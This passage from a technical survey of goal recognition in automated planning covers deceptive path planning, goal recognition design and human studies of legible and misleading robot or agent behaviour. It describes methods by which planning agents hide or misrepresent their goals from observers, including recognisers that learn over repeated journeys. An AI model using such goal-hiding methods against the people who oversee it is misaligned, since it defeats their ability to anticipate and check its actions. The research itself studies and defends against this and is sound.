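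With several rival goals, the smallest $r$ applies, because the rival that gives it can hide the true goal for longest. Inside that radius, the true goal is always the most probable, whatever route the agent took. If no position lies exactly on the radius, the agent has to use one slightly further out.

On the grid, $a=6$, $b=6$ and $c=4$, so $r=2$. The tie is at (0,4). An agent that goes up four times and then left twice hides goal A until two moves remain. No route can keep the goal hidden any closer to A, and this one is also a shortest route to A.

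The radius depends on where the rival is. If the rival were at (-2,6), two cells beyond A, $r$ would be 0, because a shortest route to the rival passes through A. The agent could then hide its goal until it stopped. If the rival were at (2,0), close to the start but in a different direction, $r$ would be 6. Moving any closer to A than the start would then reveal the agent's goal.

### What hiding costs on larger maps

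Masters and Sardina tested four ways of hiding a goal on 50 problems from two video-game maps, each with three false goals at random locations. The simplest was to go to a false goal first. The other three headed for the point on the radius where the true goal and the most likely false goal are equally likely. One took the shortest route there, one preferred positions closer to the false goal than to the true one, and one never entered a position where the true goal was the most likely.

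The table gives the average cost of each kind of path and the share that were deceptive at each of three points on the way to the radius.

| Path | Cost | Deceptive after 10% | After 50% | After 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| False goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest route to the tie | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Tie, preferring the false goal's side | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
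| Tie, avoiding all truthful positions | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding truthful positions made the journey 15% longer, while going to a false goal first made it 74% longer. Both paths stayed deceptive up to the radius. Heading only for the point where the goals tied gave a slightly shorter path, but just before the radius the true goal already looked more likely in about a quarter of cases. Ordinary paths were often deceptive near the start, because a shortest path to one goal may also lead towards another.

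The planner used essentially the same recogniser that was used to score the paths, so the two rows of 100% confirm that the methods worked as designed, but not that they would fool another observer. The search that avoided truthful positions took nearly 7,000 times as long as an ordinary one because it calculated the probabilities at each position as it went. Masters and Sardina point out that preparing a map of these probabilities in advance would remove most of the delay.

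They also expect people to realise that a visited goal is false sooner than the recogniser does. On the grid, an agent could go right twice, up four times to B and then left four times to A. When it leaves B with four moves still to go, a person would probably conclude that B was not the goal. The recogniser does not rate A as more likely than B until the agent has passed (0,4), which is two moves from B. For an observer who notices that the agent didn't stop at B, the 10-move plan hides A less well than the 6-move plan that goes straight up first.

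### Hiding a goal in any classical domain

The radius formula is harder to use outside navigation. An agent that has loaded a lorry or used up a resource may not be able to return to an earlier state at the same cost, or at all. Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, therefore look for intermediate states that an agent can pass through to confuse or mislead an observer. They compare 12 methods based on three ideas:

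- **Shared landmarks.** The planner finds the false goal that has the most landmarks in common with the true one. The agent can achieve the shared landmarks first, or it can complete the whole false goal before turning to the true one.
- **Centroids.** A centroid is a state with the lowest average cost to the candidate goals. The agent goes there first and then to its goal.
- **Minimum covering states.** In such a state, the cost of reaching the most expensive candidate goal is as low as possible. The agent again goes there first.

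On the small grid, the only minimum covering state is (0,4), which is two moves from each goal, so this method finds the same plan as Masters and Sardina's formula. All five cells from A to B are centroids, because the distances from each cell to the two goals add up to 4. A planner might therefore choose a centroid that hides nothing. A and B share no landmark except the start, so an agent that achieves shared landmarks first follows an ordinary shortest route.

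Some versions exclude the true goal when computing the centroid or covering state. With only B left, that state is B itself, so the agent makes the 10-move journey through the false goal.

Price and colleagues also define a deception score that doesn't depend on any recogniser. An action is truthful if it could begin an optimal plan for the true goal from the agent's current state, and deceptive otherwise. The score for a plan $\pi$ is

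$$\text{score}(\pi)=\frac{\text{deceptive actions}\,/\,\text{all actions}}{\left(c(\pi)-c^*\right)/\,c(\pi)},$$

where $c(\pi)$ is the plan's cost and $c^*$ the cost of an optimal plan. A plan that costs no more than the optimum scores 0. If every action costs 1, the formula simplifies to the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of extra actions.

This makes the score uninformative on an open grid. Each deceptive move takes the agent one step further from its goal and requires another move to make up for it, adding exactly two moves to the plan. Every plan with at least one deceptive move therefore scores 0.5, however long it misleads the observer. In Price and colleagues' grid experiments, which also included keys and padlocks, no method averaged above 0.50.

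### Results in three domains

Price and colleagues tested the methods on ten problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem. The observers were Mirroring, which is a planner-based recogniser, and a version of it that also uses landmarks. The table shows the average cost of the plans and the percentage of the time each recogniser did not rank the true goal first, with Mirroring listed before the landmark version.

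| Plan | Grid cost | Grid, not first | Blocks cost | Blocks, not first | Logistics cost | Logistics, not first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 6.8 | 72% / 31% | 8.0 | 54% / 33% | 13.7 | 44% / 40% |
| Nearest false goal first | 14.0 | 92% / 83% | 17.7 | 87% / 79% | 21.3 | 90% / 91% |
| False goal with most shared landmarks first | 15.6 | 88% / 85% | 21.9 | 89% / 79% | 22.3 | 90% / 91% |
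| Shared landmarks first | 6.8 | 72% / 31% | 13.0 | 61% / 40% | 17.5 | 64% / 40% |
| Centroid first | 10.8 | 79% / 69% | 10.8 | 60% / 42% | 16.7 | 48% / 41% |
| Minimum covering state first | 11.0 | 76% / 52% | 14.6 | 60% / 42% | 15.4 | 51% / 44% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Even when the agent did not try to hide its goal, the recogniser failed to rank that goal first between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the domain and the recogniser. On the grid, going to the nearest false goal first raised the figure for Mirroring from 72% to 92% but doubled the plan's cost. In logistics, the same method raised the figure from 44% to 90% and increased the plan's cost by 55%.

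The deception score ranks the methods differently. In logistics, centroid plans scored 0.81, while plans that completed a false goal first scored 0.72. But the centroid plans cost 22% more than optimal ones and raised the two recognisers' figures by only 4 points and 1 point. Price and colleagues conclude that centroids and minimum covering states performed best in logistics, which is true of their scores but not of their effect on the recognisers. A high score means that the agent's departures from an efficient plan added little to the plan's cost, even if they did not change what the observer believed.

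Using landmarks is faster than using a centroid. In logistics, the planner took about 1.4 seconds to find the false goal with the most shared landmarks and plan a route through it, compared with about two minutes when using a centroid.

A larger test in Serina, Chiari and colleagues' *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems* (2026) had similar results. It ran two recognisers, one based on landmarks and one on a neural network, on 350 problems in each of four domains. Without deception, the landmark recogniser ranked the true goal first 43.6% of the time. This fell to 28.8% when the agent first went to a centroid and 11.1% when it first completed the false goal with the most shared landmarks. The neural network's figures were 50.3%, 37.1% and 18.6%. Going to a centroid hindered recognition more here than in Price and colleagues' logistics problems, perhaps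 because Serina and colleagues chose each centroid using only the true goal and the two candidates most similar to it.

### Does an ambiguous action deceive?

Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if it leaves the true goal tied with another. Price and colleagues call the same step truthful if it is efficient, arguing that an observer who still considers the true goal possible has not been deceived. The table applies both definitions to four plans for A on the small grid.

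| Plan for A | Moves | Moves after which A is not ahead (Masters and Sardina) | Inefficient moves (Price and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left 2, up 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| up 4, left 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| right 2, up 4, left 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| left 3, up 4, right 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The plan that goes up first shows the main disagreement. It hides A as long as possible, but Price and colleagues give it a score of 0 because every move is efficient.

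The last plan shows a problem with defining deception as inefficiency. An agent might overshoot A's column to be more legible to Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 observer. Yet under Price and colleagues' definition, the third move left is deceptive and the plan scores 0.5, the same as the plan that goes through B.

Masters and Sardina's definition is better for predicting how long an observer will remain unsure, which is what the convoy needs to know. But it requires a model of that observer, and it classifies many ordinary plans as deceptive. In their tests, 40% of shortest paths were deceptive halfway to the radius. Price and colleagues' definition requires only the domain and the true goal, so it suits cases where nobody knows how the observer reasons, or where the question is whether an agent went out of its way. It can't detect hiding that requires no detour, and it can't distinguish a misleading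 detour from a clumsy or helpful one.

Masters and Vered have worked on both sides of this disagreement. Both contributed to the 2023 paper and to *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which again counts a tie as deceptive. The 2026 paper defines obfuscation separately, as making a risky goal about as probable as some other goal. When the risky goal is the true one, an exact tie is both obfuscation and deception.

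### Observers who expect to be deceived

Masters and Sardina acknowledge that they assume a naive observer, one that does not expect deception. They consider this assumption reasonable when the observer meets the agent only once. Misleading plans depend on it more than ambiguous plans do.

Suppose agents that want B go right twice and up four times, while agents that want A take the same route to B and then turn back. By the time the agent reaches B, the 2010 observer gives B a probability of 0.97. An observer who knows both habits and initially thinks the goals equally likely gives each goal 0.5 until the agent stops or turns back. The detour makes the plan for A four moves longer without misleading this observer.

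This holds more generally. Suppose an observer knows how likely each of $n$ goals is beforehand and how the agent chooses its route for each one. After seeing actions $O$, the observer gives goal $g$ a probability of $P(g\mid O)$, and $g$ really is the true goal that often. The average probability that the observer gives to the true goal is therefore

$$\sum_g P(g\mid O)^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}.$$

An agent can sometimes mislead an observer who sees every action, but not on average. The best it can do is keep all the goals looking equally likely to the observer, and an ambiguous plan can do this without visiting a false goal.

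An ambiguous plan can still reveal the goal to an observer who can run the planner. With a third goal C at (4,4) on the grid, a planner that uses Masters and Sardina's method still sends an agent whose goal is A up four times first. But B now lies on a shortest route to C, so all 15 shortest routes to B are deceptive, and the planner might choose one that starts to the right. It might do the same for C. An observer who ran the planner for each goal would then know that a first move up means A.

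In *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020) hide the agent's destination by planning the routes to all possible destinations together. They assume that the observer may know all these routes, and they measure how far the agent still has to go when only one destination fits what the observer has seen. The planner can either find the lowest-cost set of routes that keeps this distance below a limit or minimize the distance within a cost limit.

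With only A and B on the grid, the planner can use "up 4, left 2" for A and "up 4, right 2" for B. An observer who knows both routes can't tell which goal the agent is heading for until the fifth move, with one move left. Allowing more moves would not improve on this, because the distance between the two closest goals limits how near the agent can get to its destination without revealing it.

A destination far from all the others is harder to hide. Routes to some other destinations have to pass close to it before turning away, so agents heading for those destinations must take detours to keep it hidden. In one of Bernardini and colleagues' examples, with four destinations on a 10-by-10 grid, the route to each destination was first chosen separately, and an observer who had learned the routes could recognise one destination immediately. Planning the routes together kept that destination hidden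 for four steps, with the same maximum cost. On 200-by-200 grids with 12 destinations, the planner took less than four minutes on average.

As with *k*-ambiguous plans, this protection ignores how likely each goal is, so an observer who knows that agents go to A nine times out of ten would still guess A.

An observer may also act on its suspicions before the agent reaches its goal. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) notes that the earlier methods it reviews assume a passive observer who can't interfere with the agent's surroundings. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) model a game between an attacker with a secret goal and a defender who moves resources to where they seem most needed. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy and the defender's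 beliefs account for the attacker's strategy. In the equilibrium they find, the attacker chooses at random between shortest and longer paths. If it always took the same kind of path to a given goal, the defender could recognise the goal from that pattern.

Serina and colleagues tried a simpler defence that works without knowing the agent's strategy. After each action, their program adds the number of actions taken so far to the estimated distance to each goal. If the total for a goal keeps rising, the agent is probably not heading there, and the program lowers that goal's score.

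This recovered only part of the loss. On plans that completed a false goal first, the landmark recogniser ranked the true goal first 16.1% of the time, up from 11.1%, and the neural network did so 19.6% of the time, up from 18.6%. In logistics, the defence made both recognisers slightly worse. The gains may be small because the defence initially counts against the true goal, as it does in the 10-move plan through B. During the first two moves of that plan, the total for A rises from 6 to 10 while the total for B stays at 6. B's total starts to rise only after the agent has left B.

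### Observers who learn from earlier journeys

An observer who watches the same agent repeatedly doesn't need to know its strategy in advance. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 49-by-49 and 100-by-100 grids with obstacles and five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on shortest paths. On each journey, it saw the first 40% to 60% of the route and predicted the goal. The observer then received the full route and the true goal and updated its network, while the agent received the observer's prediction. Each run had 400 journeys, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

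One of the methods tested comes from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021). It is designed to keep several goals plausible to a fixed observer, which judges actions by how efficient they are for each goal. In the test, the observer learned from each journey. The method worked well at first, because the observer had seen only direct routes. But the agent kept using much the same route, and the observer learned to associate it with the true goal. By the last journey, the observer recognised the goal early on.

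An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every journey also became worse at hiding its goal, because each adjustment responded to a version of the observer that had since improved. Cao and colleagues' own method adds a second update after every two journeys, which changes the starting point for later adjustments. With this method, the agent kept varying its routes, and the observer gave the true goal a lower probability than with any other method throughout the 400 journeys, although the routes were slightly longer.

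In a further test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer rated most likely. The pirates caught the agent more often as the observer learned from more journeys, whichever method the agent used. The capture rate rose most slowly with Cao and colleagues' method.

The experiment gives the agent a large advantage, because the observer reveals its predictions after every journey. A real opponent would probably keep them secret. The observer also learns slowly, making one small adjustment per journey based on the latest route. An observer that reviewed all the earlier routes might catch up with the agent.

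It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the agent anticipating the observer. In the paper's mathematical argument, the method's advantage comes from a term in the second update that accounts for how the observer will learn. But to save computation, the program uses a simplified update that leaves out some of the higher-order terms.

The paper gives two accounts of how the true goal was chosen. In one it changes with each journey, and in the other it is set at the start of each run. If the goal stayed the same for all 400 journeys, the observer could improve just by learning which goal the agent preferred, so the fixed method's decline would not show that its routes had become recognisable.

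## Can changing the domain make goals easier to recognise?

Legible planning works only if the agent tries to be understood. Someone who controls the domain can instead change what agents can do, so that even an agent that ignores the observer shows its goal early. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced this approach in *Goal Recognition Design*. In their main example, passengers walk from an airport entrance to either the domestic or the international gates, and security staff want to know early which gates each passenger is heading for. The operator can put up barriers that separate the two groups without making anyone walk further.

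### Worst-case distinctiveness

Worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is the largest number of actions an agent can take while still following an optimal plan for more than one candidate goal:

$$\text{WCD}=\max\{\,|\pi| \;:\; \pi \text{ begins an optimal plan for } G \text{ and one for } G',\; G\neq G'\,\}$$

If the WCD is 0, the first action of any optimal agent reveals its goal.

The airport example has the same layout as the small grid from the first section. Optimal plans for A use only left and up moves, and optimal plans for B use only right and up moves. A plan for A and a plan for B can share at most their first four moves, all up, so the WCD is 4. If the designer blocks the cell (0,1), every optimal plan for A starts with a left move and every optimal plan for B starts with a right move, so the WCD falls to 0. Five of the 15 optimal plans for each goal remain, and they still take six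 moves.

The WCD measures only the worst case. On the open grid, an agent that picked one of A's 15 optimal plans at random would average 1.3 moves before first moving left.

A WCD of 0 can also still leave some observers uncertain. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 recogniser becomes certain because it keeps only the goals that fit an optimal plan. But with (0,1) blocked, their 2010 recogniser gives A a probability of 0.88 after one move left. This is up from 0.81 on the open grid because every six-move plan for A now has to begin with that move.

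### Computing the WCD and lowering it

Checking every optimal plan for every goal would take too long in most domains. Keren and colleagues instead turn each pair of goals into a single planning problem:

1. Two imaginary agents start in the same state, each with one of the two goals.
2. While they stay together, they take the same actions and get a small discount on each one.
3. Once they split up, they pay the full price and cannot rejoin.

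The lowest-cost solution keeps the agents together for as long as possible. The total discount must be less than the cost of one action, so that a detour never lowers the total cost. On the open grid, with a discount of 0.1 per shared move, splitting up immediately has a total cost of 12, while moving up together four times before splitting has a total cost of $4\times1.9+4=11.6$. The WCD for the pair is the number of shared actions, here 4. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest value, so 20 goals require solving 190 planning problems.

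To lower the WCD, the program tries removing one action, then two, and so on. It rejects any change that increases the cost of reaching a goal. Among the changes that give the lowest WCD, it chooses the one that removes the fewest actions. It needs to consider only actions in the two plans it has just found, because if both plans remain possible, their shared beginning does too. On the small grid, this leaves 8 of the 116 possible moves to try first.

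A designer can also restrict an action without removing it. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) add preconditions to actions, for example by requiring the agent to collect a key before it can enter its goal. If the key to A were at (-2,0), an agent heading for A would have to go left twice first. The shortest route would still take six moves, and the WCD would be 0 without any barrier.

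### How much redesign helps

In the 2014 tests, the program had 30 minutes for each problem. It lowered the WCD in 47% of problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in logistics and 9% in block words.

The 2019 tests used two candidate goals per problem and allowed up to four changes that removed or restricted actions. The table gives results for an observer who sees every action. The last two columns assume optimal agents, and the average reduction includes problems that did not improve.

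| Domain | WCD, optimal agents | WCD, up to 3 extra moves | Problems improved | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 12.1 | 82% | 1.29 |
| IPC-grid+ (a second grid domain) | 9.5 | 12.1 | 50% | 0.57 |
| Block words | 7.0 | 10.1 | 61% | 0.52 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 5.3 | 50% | 1.01 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 8.5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |

The table omits logistics, for which the paper reports an average WCD of 0 before redesign but an average reduction of 1.78. These two figures cannot both be right.

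Redesign often helped in grid navigation, but it reduced average WCD by only about an eighth. It did not help in intrusion detection. Persiani and Hellström also found no plans more legible than the optimal ones in a domain also called intrusion detection, which suggests that its plans leave little room for either method to make goals easier to recognise.

When the observer misses some actions, the designer can add sensors instead of changing what the agent does. Adding sensors lowered the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) in 71% of the intrusion detection problems with hidden actions. Removing actions still didn't help in any of them.

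*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) presents a faster method. Its program first lists the optimal plans for all the goals and then removes actions from that list, so it doesn't need to solve new planning problems after each change. On the grid problems that both programs improved, it lowered the average WCD from 4.2 to 1.8 in about 8 seconds, while the 2014 program lowered it to 2.2 in 345 seconds. But the new program improved only about 16% of the 300 problems tested across five domains within 15 minutes. Some of the others may have had no solution, and on some the program ran out of time.

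### When agents take detours

A barrier that works when agents take optimal routes may fail if they waste a few moves. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extended the method to agents that take inefficient routes, whether deliberately or not. The designer sets a limit on the extra cost, and the WCD then covers every plan within that limit.

Suppose agents on the small grid can waste up to two moves. The WCD of the open grid rises to 6, because an agent can take six moves to reach (0,4) and still be two moves from either goal. Blocking (0,1) no longer helps, because the agent can also reach (0,4) in six moves by going left, up twice, right and up twice.

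Keren and colleagues (2019) report that three barriers bring the WCD back to 0 in the airport example. On the small grid, blocking (-1,1), (0,1) and (1,1) brings it to 0 if agents never retrace their steps. If agents can retrace their steps, one can step left and back and still have enough moves to reach either goal, so the WCD is 2.

A limit on wasted moves does not predict which detours people take. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore learned a model of human behaviour from 200 people who played navigation games on 6-by-6 grids. A neural network trained on the games predicted 84% of the players' moves, compared with 71% when assuming that people take a shortest path.

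The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 grids, making up to 20 changes to each. Another 200 people played on the original grids or on one of three redesigned versions. On the grids designed with the learned model, people with different goals generally shared the fewest moves, and a goal recogniser was most accurate. The recogniser used the same learned model as the designer, which may have favoured those grids. The count of shared moves does not depend on that model, so it is better evidence that the redesign worked.

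### Changing what the agent knows

A designer may be able to influence an agent's route just by giving it information. *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents* (Keren, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that doesn't know everything about its surroundings and an observer who does. Before the agent sets off, the observer can reveal a limited number of true facts to it.

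In their example, an agent crosses a grid with hidden pits and monsters. It plans by assuming the best about cells it hasn't seen, and among equally short routes it prefers the one that requires the fewest assumptions. An agent heading for the first goal starts by going up, but one heading for the second could go up or right. In the worst case, the observer cannot tell which goal the agent is heading for, and the WCD is 4.

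If the observer reveals that a certain cell on the route to the right is safe, that route requires fewer assumptions. An agent heading for the second goal then goes right, and the WCD falls to 0. But if the observer also reveals that a certain cell on the route up is safe, the two routes are equally attractive again and the ambiguity returns. Telling the agent everything also gives a WCD of 4.

More information can therefore make a goal harder to recognise. Removing actions can't have this effect on optimal agents if the cost of reaching each goal stays the same, because it can't create new optimal plans. So a program that chooses which facts to reveal can't rely on the shortcuts used for barriers. Keren, Xu and colleagues' program instead ignores facts that are irrelevant to every candidate goal, such as the location of a key that opens none of them.

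They tested the method in seven domains, revealing one or two facts per problem. With an optimal planner, the average reduction in WCD ranged from 0.09 in a version of the pits-and-monsters domain to 3.91 in a version of logistics. These averages leave out problems that the program didn't finish, and it finished only 19% of the problems in one domain. The method also assumes that the agent doesn't know the observer's aim. An agent that knew this aim might reason about why it had been told about one safe cell and not the other.

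### Agents that want to mislead

A redesigned domain can also make an observer too confident. On the grid with (0,1) blocked, an agent heading for A can go right once, up four times and left three times. An observer who expects optimal plans is certain that the goal is B for the first five moves. This route is two moves longer than the shortest route to A.

The agent could have followed the same plan on the open grid, so the barrier doesn't create the opportunity to mislead. But an observer who relies on the barrier may be misled into sending help, or guards, to B after the first move. With the barrier in place, the last deceptive point that Masters and Sardina's formula allows is still at (0,4), two moves from A.

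However, the barrier does force the agent to take a longer route to hide its goal. On the open grid, it could hide the goal for four moves without a detour, but now any attempt to hide it adds at least two moves. With all three cells blocked, an eight-move plan can mislead the observer only by stepping right and coming straight back. Any plan for A that goes further right takes at least 10 moves.

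An observer can avoid being misled by allowing for detours, but then has to wait longer. With only (0,1) blocked, an observer who allows for two wasted moves may watch six moves without knowing the goal. The guarantee also fails if the agent is willing to waste more moves than the designer expected.

An agent can also use the designer's methods. The calculation that finds the WCD also finds a plan that stays ambiguous for that long. On the open grid, this plan is "up 4, left 2" for A. Someone who controls the domain can also redesign it to protect privacy. Pozanco and colleagues show that removing four moves from this layout is enough to hide every optimal agent's goal for its first four steps. On the small grid, the designer could remove the moves up into (-2,4), (-1,4), (1,4) and (2,4). Every optimal plan for either goal would then begin with four moves up.

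### Redesign or legible planning?

Redesign is most useful when agents have no reason to cooperate, or when many different agents pass through the same domain. An airport operator can't ask every passenger to walk in a way that makes their destination clear, but it can put up a barrier that affects all of them. For this to work, the operator has to know the candidate goals and the passengers have to take reasonably efficient routes.

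Changing the domain can lengthen the routes to goals that are not on the list. Suppose some agents on the grid are going to M at (0,4), straight above the start. Blocking (0,1) lengthens their journey from four moves to six. If the designer adds M to the list of goals, the program will reject that barrier. To reach a WCD of 0 without lengthening any route, the designer would have to remove eight moves instead. These could be all the moves left and right out of the four cells directly above the start.

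Many domains are also hard to change. In *Solving Navigation-Based Goal Recognition Design Problems with Action Graphs*, Harman and Simoens note that, as far as they know, navigation actions are the only ones a designer can realistically prevent in places where people live or work. A designer can put a wall across a room but can't easily stop someone from picking up a cup. Designers may have more options when they also define the available actions, as with a software agent's tools.

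If the agent is willing to cooperate and has a choice of routes, legible planning is usually simpler than changing the domain. On the open grid, an agent heading for A can go left first without lengthening its route. An agent in a walled corridor can't do this, but a designer could open exits to the left and right at the start of the corridor, which would let a cooperative agent turn off immediately. The WCD would still be 4, because an agent that ignored the observer could still walk straight up.

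## Do people and language models read plans as the planners assume?

Most tests of legible and goal-hiding plans use a simulated observer, often the same recogniser that the planner used to choose its actions. A planner can do well in such a test and still wrongly predict what other observers will infer, as MacNally and colleagues' planner did when the observer counted landmarks instead of comparing plan costs. Studies with people are fewer, but they show that people's judgements differ from a recogniser's in several ways. More recently, researchers have tested language models, both as observers and as substitutes for people.

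### How people judge goals

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) compares people's judgements with those of a planner-based recogniser in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes a box to a marked cell. The player can't pull the box, so one wrong push can make a goal unreachable.

The researchers recruited 100 people and kept the data from 95. The participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of which had no solution. They then looked at maps with two marked cells and judged which cell another player was aiming for. They answered on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted into probabilities. On some maps, the participants saw no moves before judging. On others, they saw two forced moves and then the player's first real choice, which sometimes came after a long pause.

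The player's moves had the largest effect. On maps where the moves could distinguish the goals and only one goal was reachable, participants gave the reachable goal an average probability of 0.56 before seeing any moves. This rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards it and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the unreachable one. People were therefore quite willing to believe that a player was trying to do something impossible. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser, by contrast, always ranks a reachable goal above an unreachable one, because no plan exists for an unreachable goal.

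Participants also expected players to pursue easier goals. Zhang and colleagues captured this with a simple formula for the prior. Each goal has a difficulty $s$, which is 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, and an unreachable goal counts as being as difficult as the hardest reachable one. The prior for the first of two goals is then

$$P(G_1)=\frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the judgements people made before seeing any moves. On the small grid, A and B are equally far away, so each would have a prior of 0.5. If the candidates were A and the nearer goal M at (0,4), their difficulties would be 11 and 9, and M would have a prior of 0.55. A planner that assumes equal priors may therefore slightly underestimate how long people take to recognise a distant goal.

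Pauses affected participants' guesses about the player's goal on some maps. When one goal was much easier than the other, participants gave the easy goal a probability of 0.86 if the player moved quickly and 0.75 if the player hesitated. Classical planning doesn't model thinking time, so a robot that stops to compute its next action may give people a signal that its planner doesn't account for.

Zhang and colleagues tested which recogniser best predicted people's answers. Ramírez and Geffner's method did much worse than one that simulated a player who looks only some way ahead and keeps planning while moving. But the test put the older method at a disadvantage, because on two of the three kinds of map the researchers had deliberately made the moves fit both goals, which gave it no basis for favouring either one. Its predictions might match people's answers better on an open grid, where the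 shortest routes are easy to see.

### Do people understand legible behaviour sooner?

The clearest figures come from robot motion. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot that shares control with a person and infers the person's goal. Participants correctly identified the goal the robot had inferred in 54 of 100 trials with standard motion, 96 of 100 with moderately legible motion and 99 of 100 with highly legible motion. Their average rating of the collaboration rose from 4.25 with standard motion to 7.00 with moderately legible motion, but highly legible motion did not raise it further (6.95). This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that exaggerating motion helps only up to a point.

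There is less evidence for tasks made up of discrete steps. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) reports "initial empirical evidence" that people interpret legible behaviour better when actions have uncertain outcomes. In *Guess what I'm doing*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) developed a faster method for the same kind of task. Their planner uses a reward similar to Dragan's legibility score to turn the task into an ordinary Markov decision process, without tracking the observer's beliefs. They validated the resulting behaviour in a user study where people watched a mobile robot and inferred its goal.

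Faria and colleagues also tested an observer program that watches an agent and learns what reward it is pursuing. The program learned faster from legible demonstrations than from optimal ones, so legible behaviour may also help teach other agents.

People may interpret a plan differently if they suspect that their list of candidate goals is incomplete. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) tested this with a robot that could fetch either coffee or mail. The robot couldn't move backwards, so once it had gone far enough right, it could no longer reach the mail. An observer who considered only these two goals should then be certain that it wanted coffee. But the researchers told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and they added a plant and a rubbish bin to the picture. The results supported their hypothesis that, under these conditions,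 a plan that looks strange is no longer legible.

Similarly, on the small grid, if an agent overshot A's column to signal its goal, a person might think it was heading for something further left. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 observer can't make this mistake because A and B are its only candidate goals. The paper recommends plans that reveal the goal but still look fairly normal. On the grid, that would mean going left twice and then up.

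The observer's position can also matter. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared several mathematical models of legible motion with people's judgements, using robot movements that none of the models had generated. The legibility of a movement depended on the viewing angle, which only one of the models took into account. Faria and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot served water to groups of three people. Legible movements generally helped, but from some seats the robot appeared to reach towards someone else.

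### Can a planner hide its goal from people?

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, tested misleading paths on 560 people recruited online. Their planner predicts what an observer will believe at each position and looks for a path that makes a false goal seem more likely than the true one. Each participant saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path on a grid, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence.

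The first study had 320 participants and used a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two goals. It compared four paths:

- the shortest path
- a path that visits the false goal first, as in Masters and Sardina's method
- a path from an older robotics method, which starts with the shortest path and improves it gradually
- the new planner's path

People guessed the wrong goal about ten times as often with the new planner as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with the robotics method. The new planner and the false-goal-first method both misled people until about halfway along the path. With the robotics method, people were confident of the true goal soon after the first quarter of the path.

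The second study had 240 participants and four candidate goals. The false goal nearest to the true one was on a shortest path to the true goal, so visiting it first disguised nothing. The new planner misled people significantly more often than the method that visits the nearest false goal first. Its advantage over the robotics method was not significant for people's first guess, but it kept the true goal out of their top two guesses more often.

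These results show that a misleading path can deceive people, and that a simple rule such as "visit the nearest false goal" can fail completely on some maps. But each study used only one map and one path per method, so even with hundreds of participants the results may not apply to other layouts. The statistics reported for the first study fit 240 people and three methods, not 320 and four, so the main test may have left out one group. Savas and colleagues did not test ambiguous paths, because earlier research on robots had found misleading ones more deceptive.

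The 69 participants in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* knew that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each saw 38 partial paths, drawn at random from 40 maps and four agents. One agent took the best route, another kept several goals plausible, and the other two deliberately acted inefficiently to different degrees. Participants estimated the probability of each destination after seeing 25%, 50% or 75% of a path.

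The agents that hid their goals were generally harder to read, especially on maps with five candidate goals. People were also less accurate than the simulated recogniser when the agent was honest. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random, and on average they rated a false goal as more likely than the honest agent's true one. The researchers suggest that the participants suspected a trick. If so, suspicion makes honest behaviour harder to read. But the study had no group without the warning, so some of the errors may just reflect how hard it is to judge distances by eye.

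Hiding a goal was not always worthwhile. On maps with three goals, participants who had seen 75% of the path were slightly more accurate with the ambiguous agent than with the honest one, but the difference was under 3 percentage points and probably noise. The less efficient of the other two agents hid its goal better, but on some maps its route was more than four times as long as the best one. Participants had little incentive to guess carefully, since they earned $4 for completing the task.

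### Showing people the evidence

Another way to help an observer is to explain what the agent's actions suggest. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) collected 864 explanations from people who had watched others play Sokoban or the strategy game StarCraft. They used the explanations to design a program that explains a recogniser's prediction by pointing to the most telling action. In Sokoban, the program's explanations matched people's in over 73% of scenarios.

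The program measures evidence by how far the odds of a goal have moved from their starting value. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), the weight of evidence for goal $g$ after observations $O$ is

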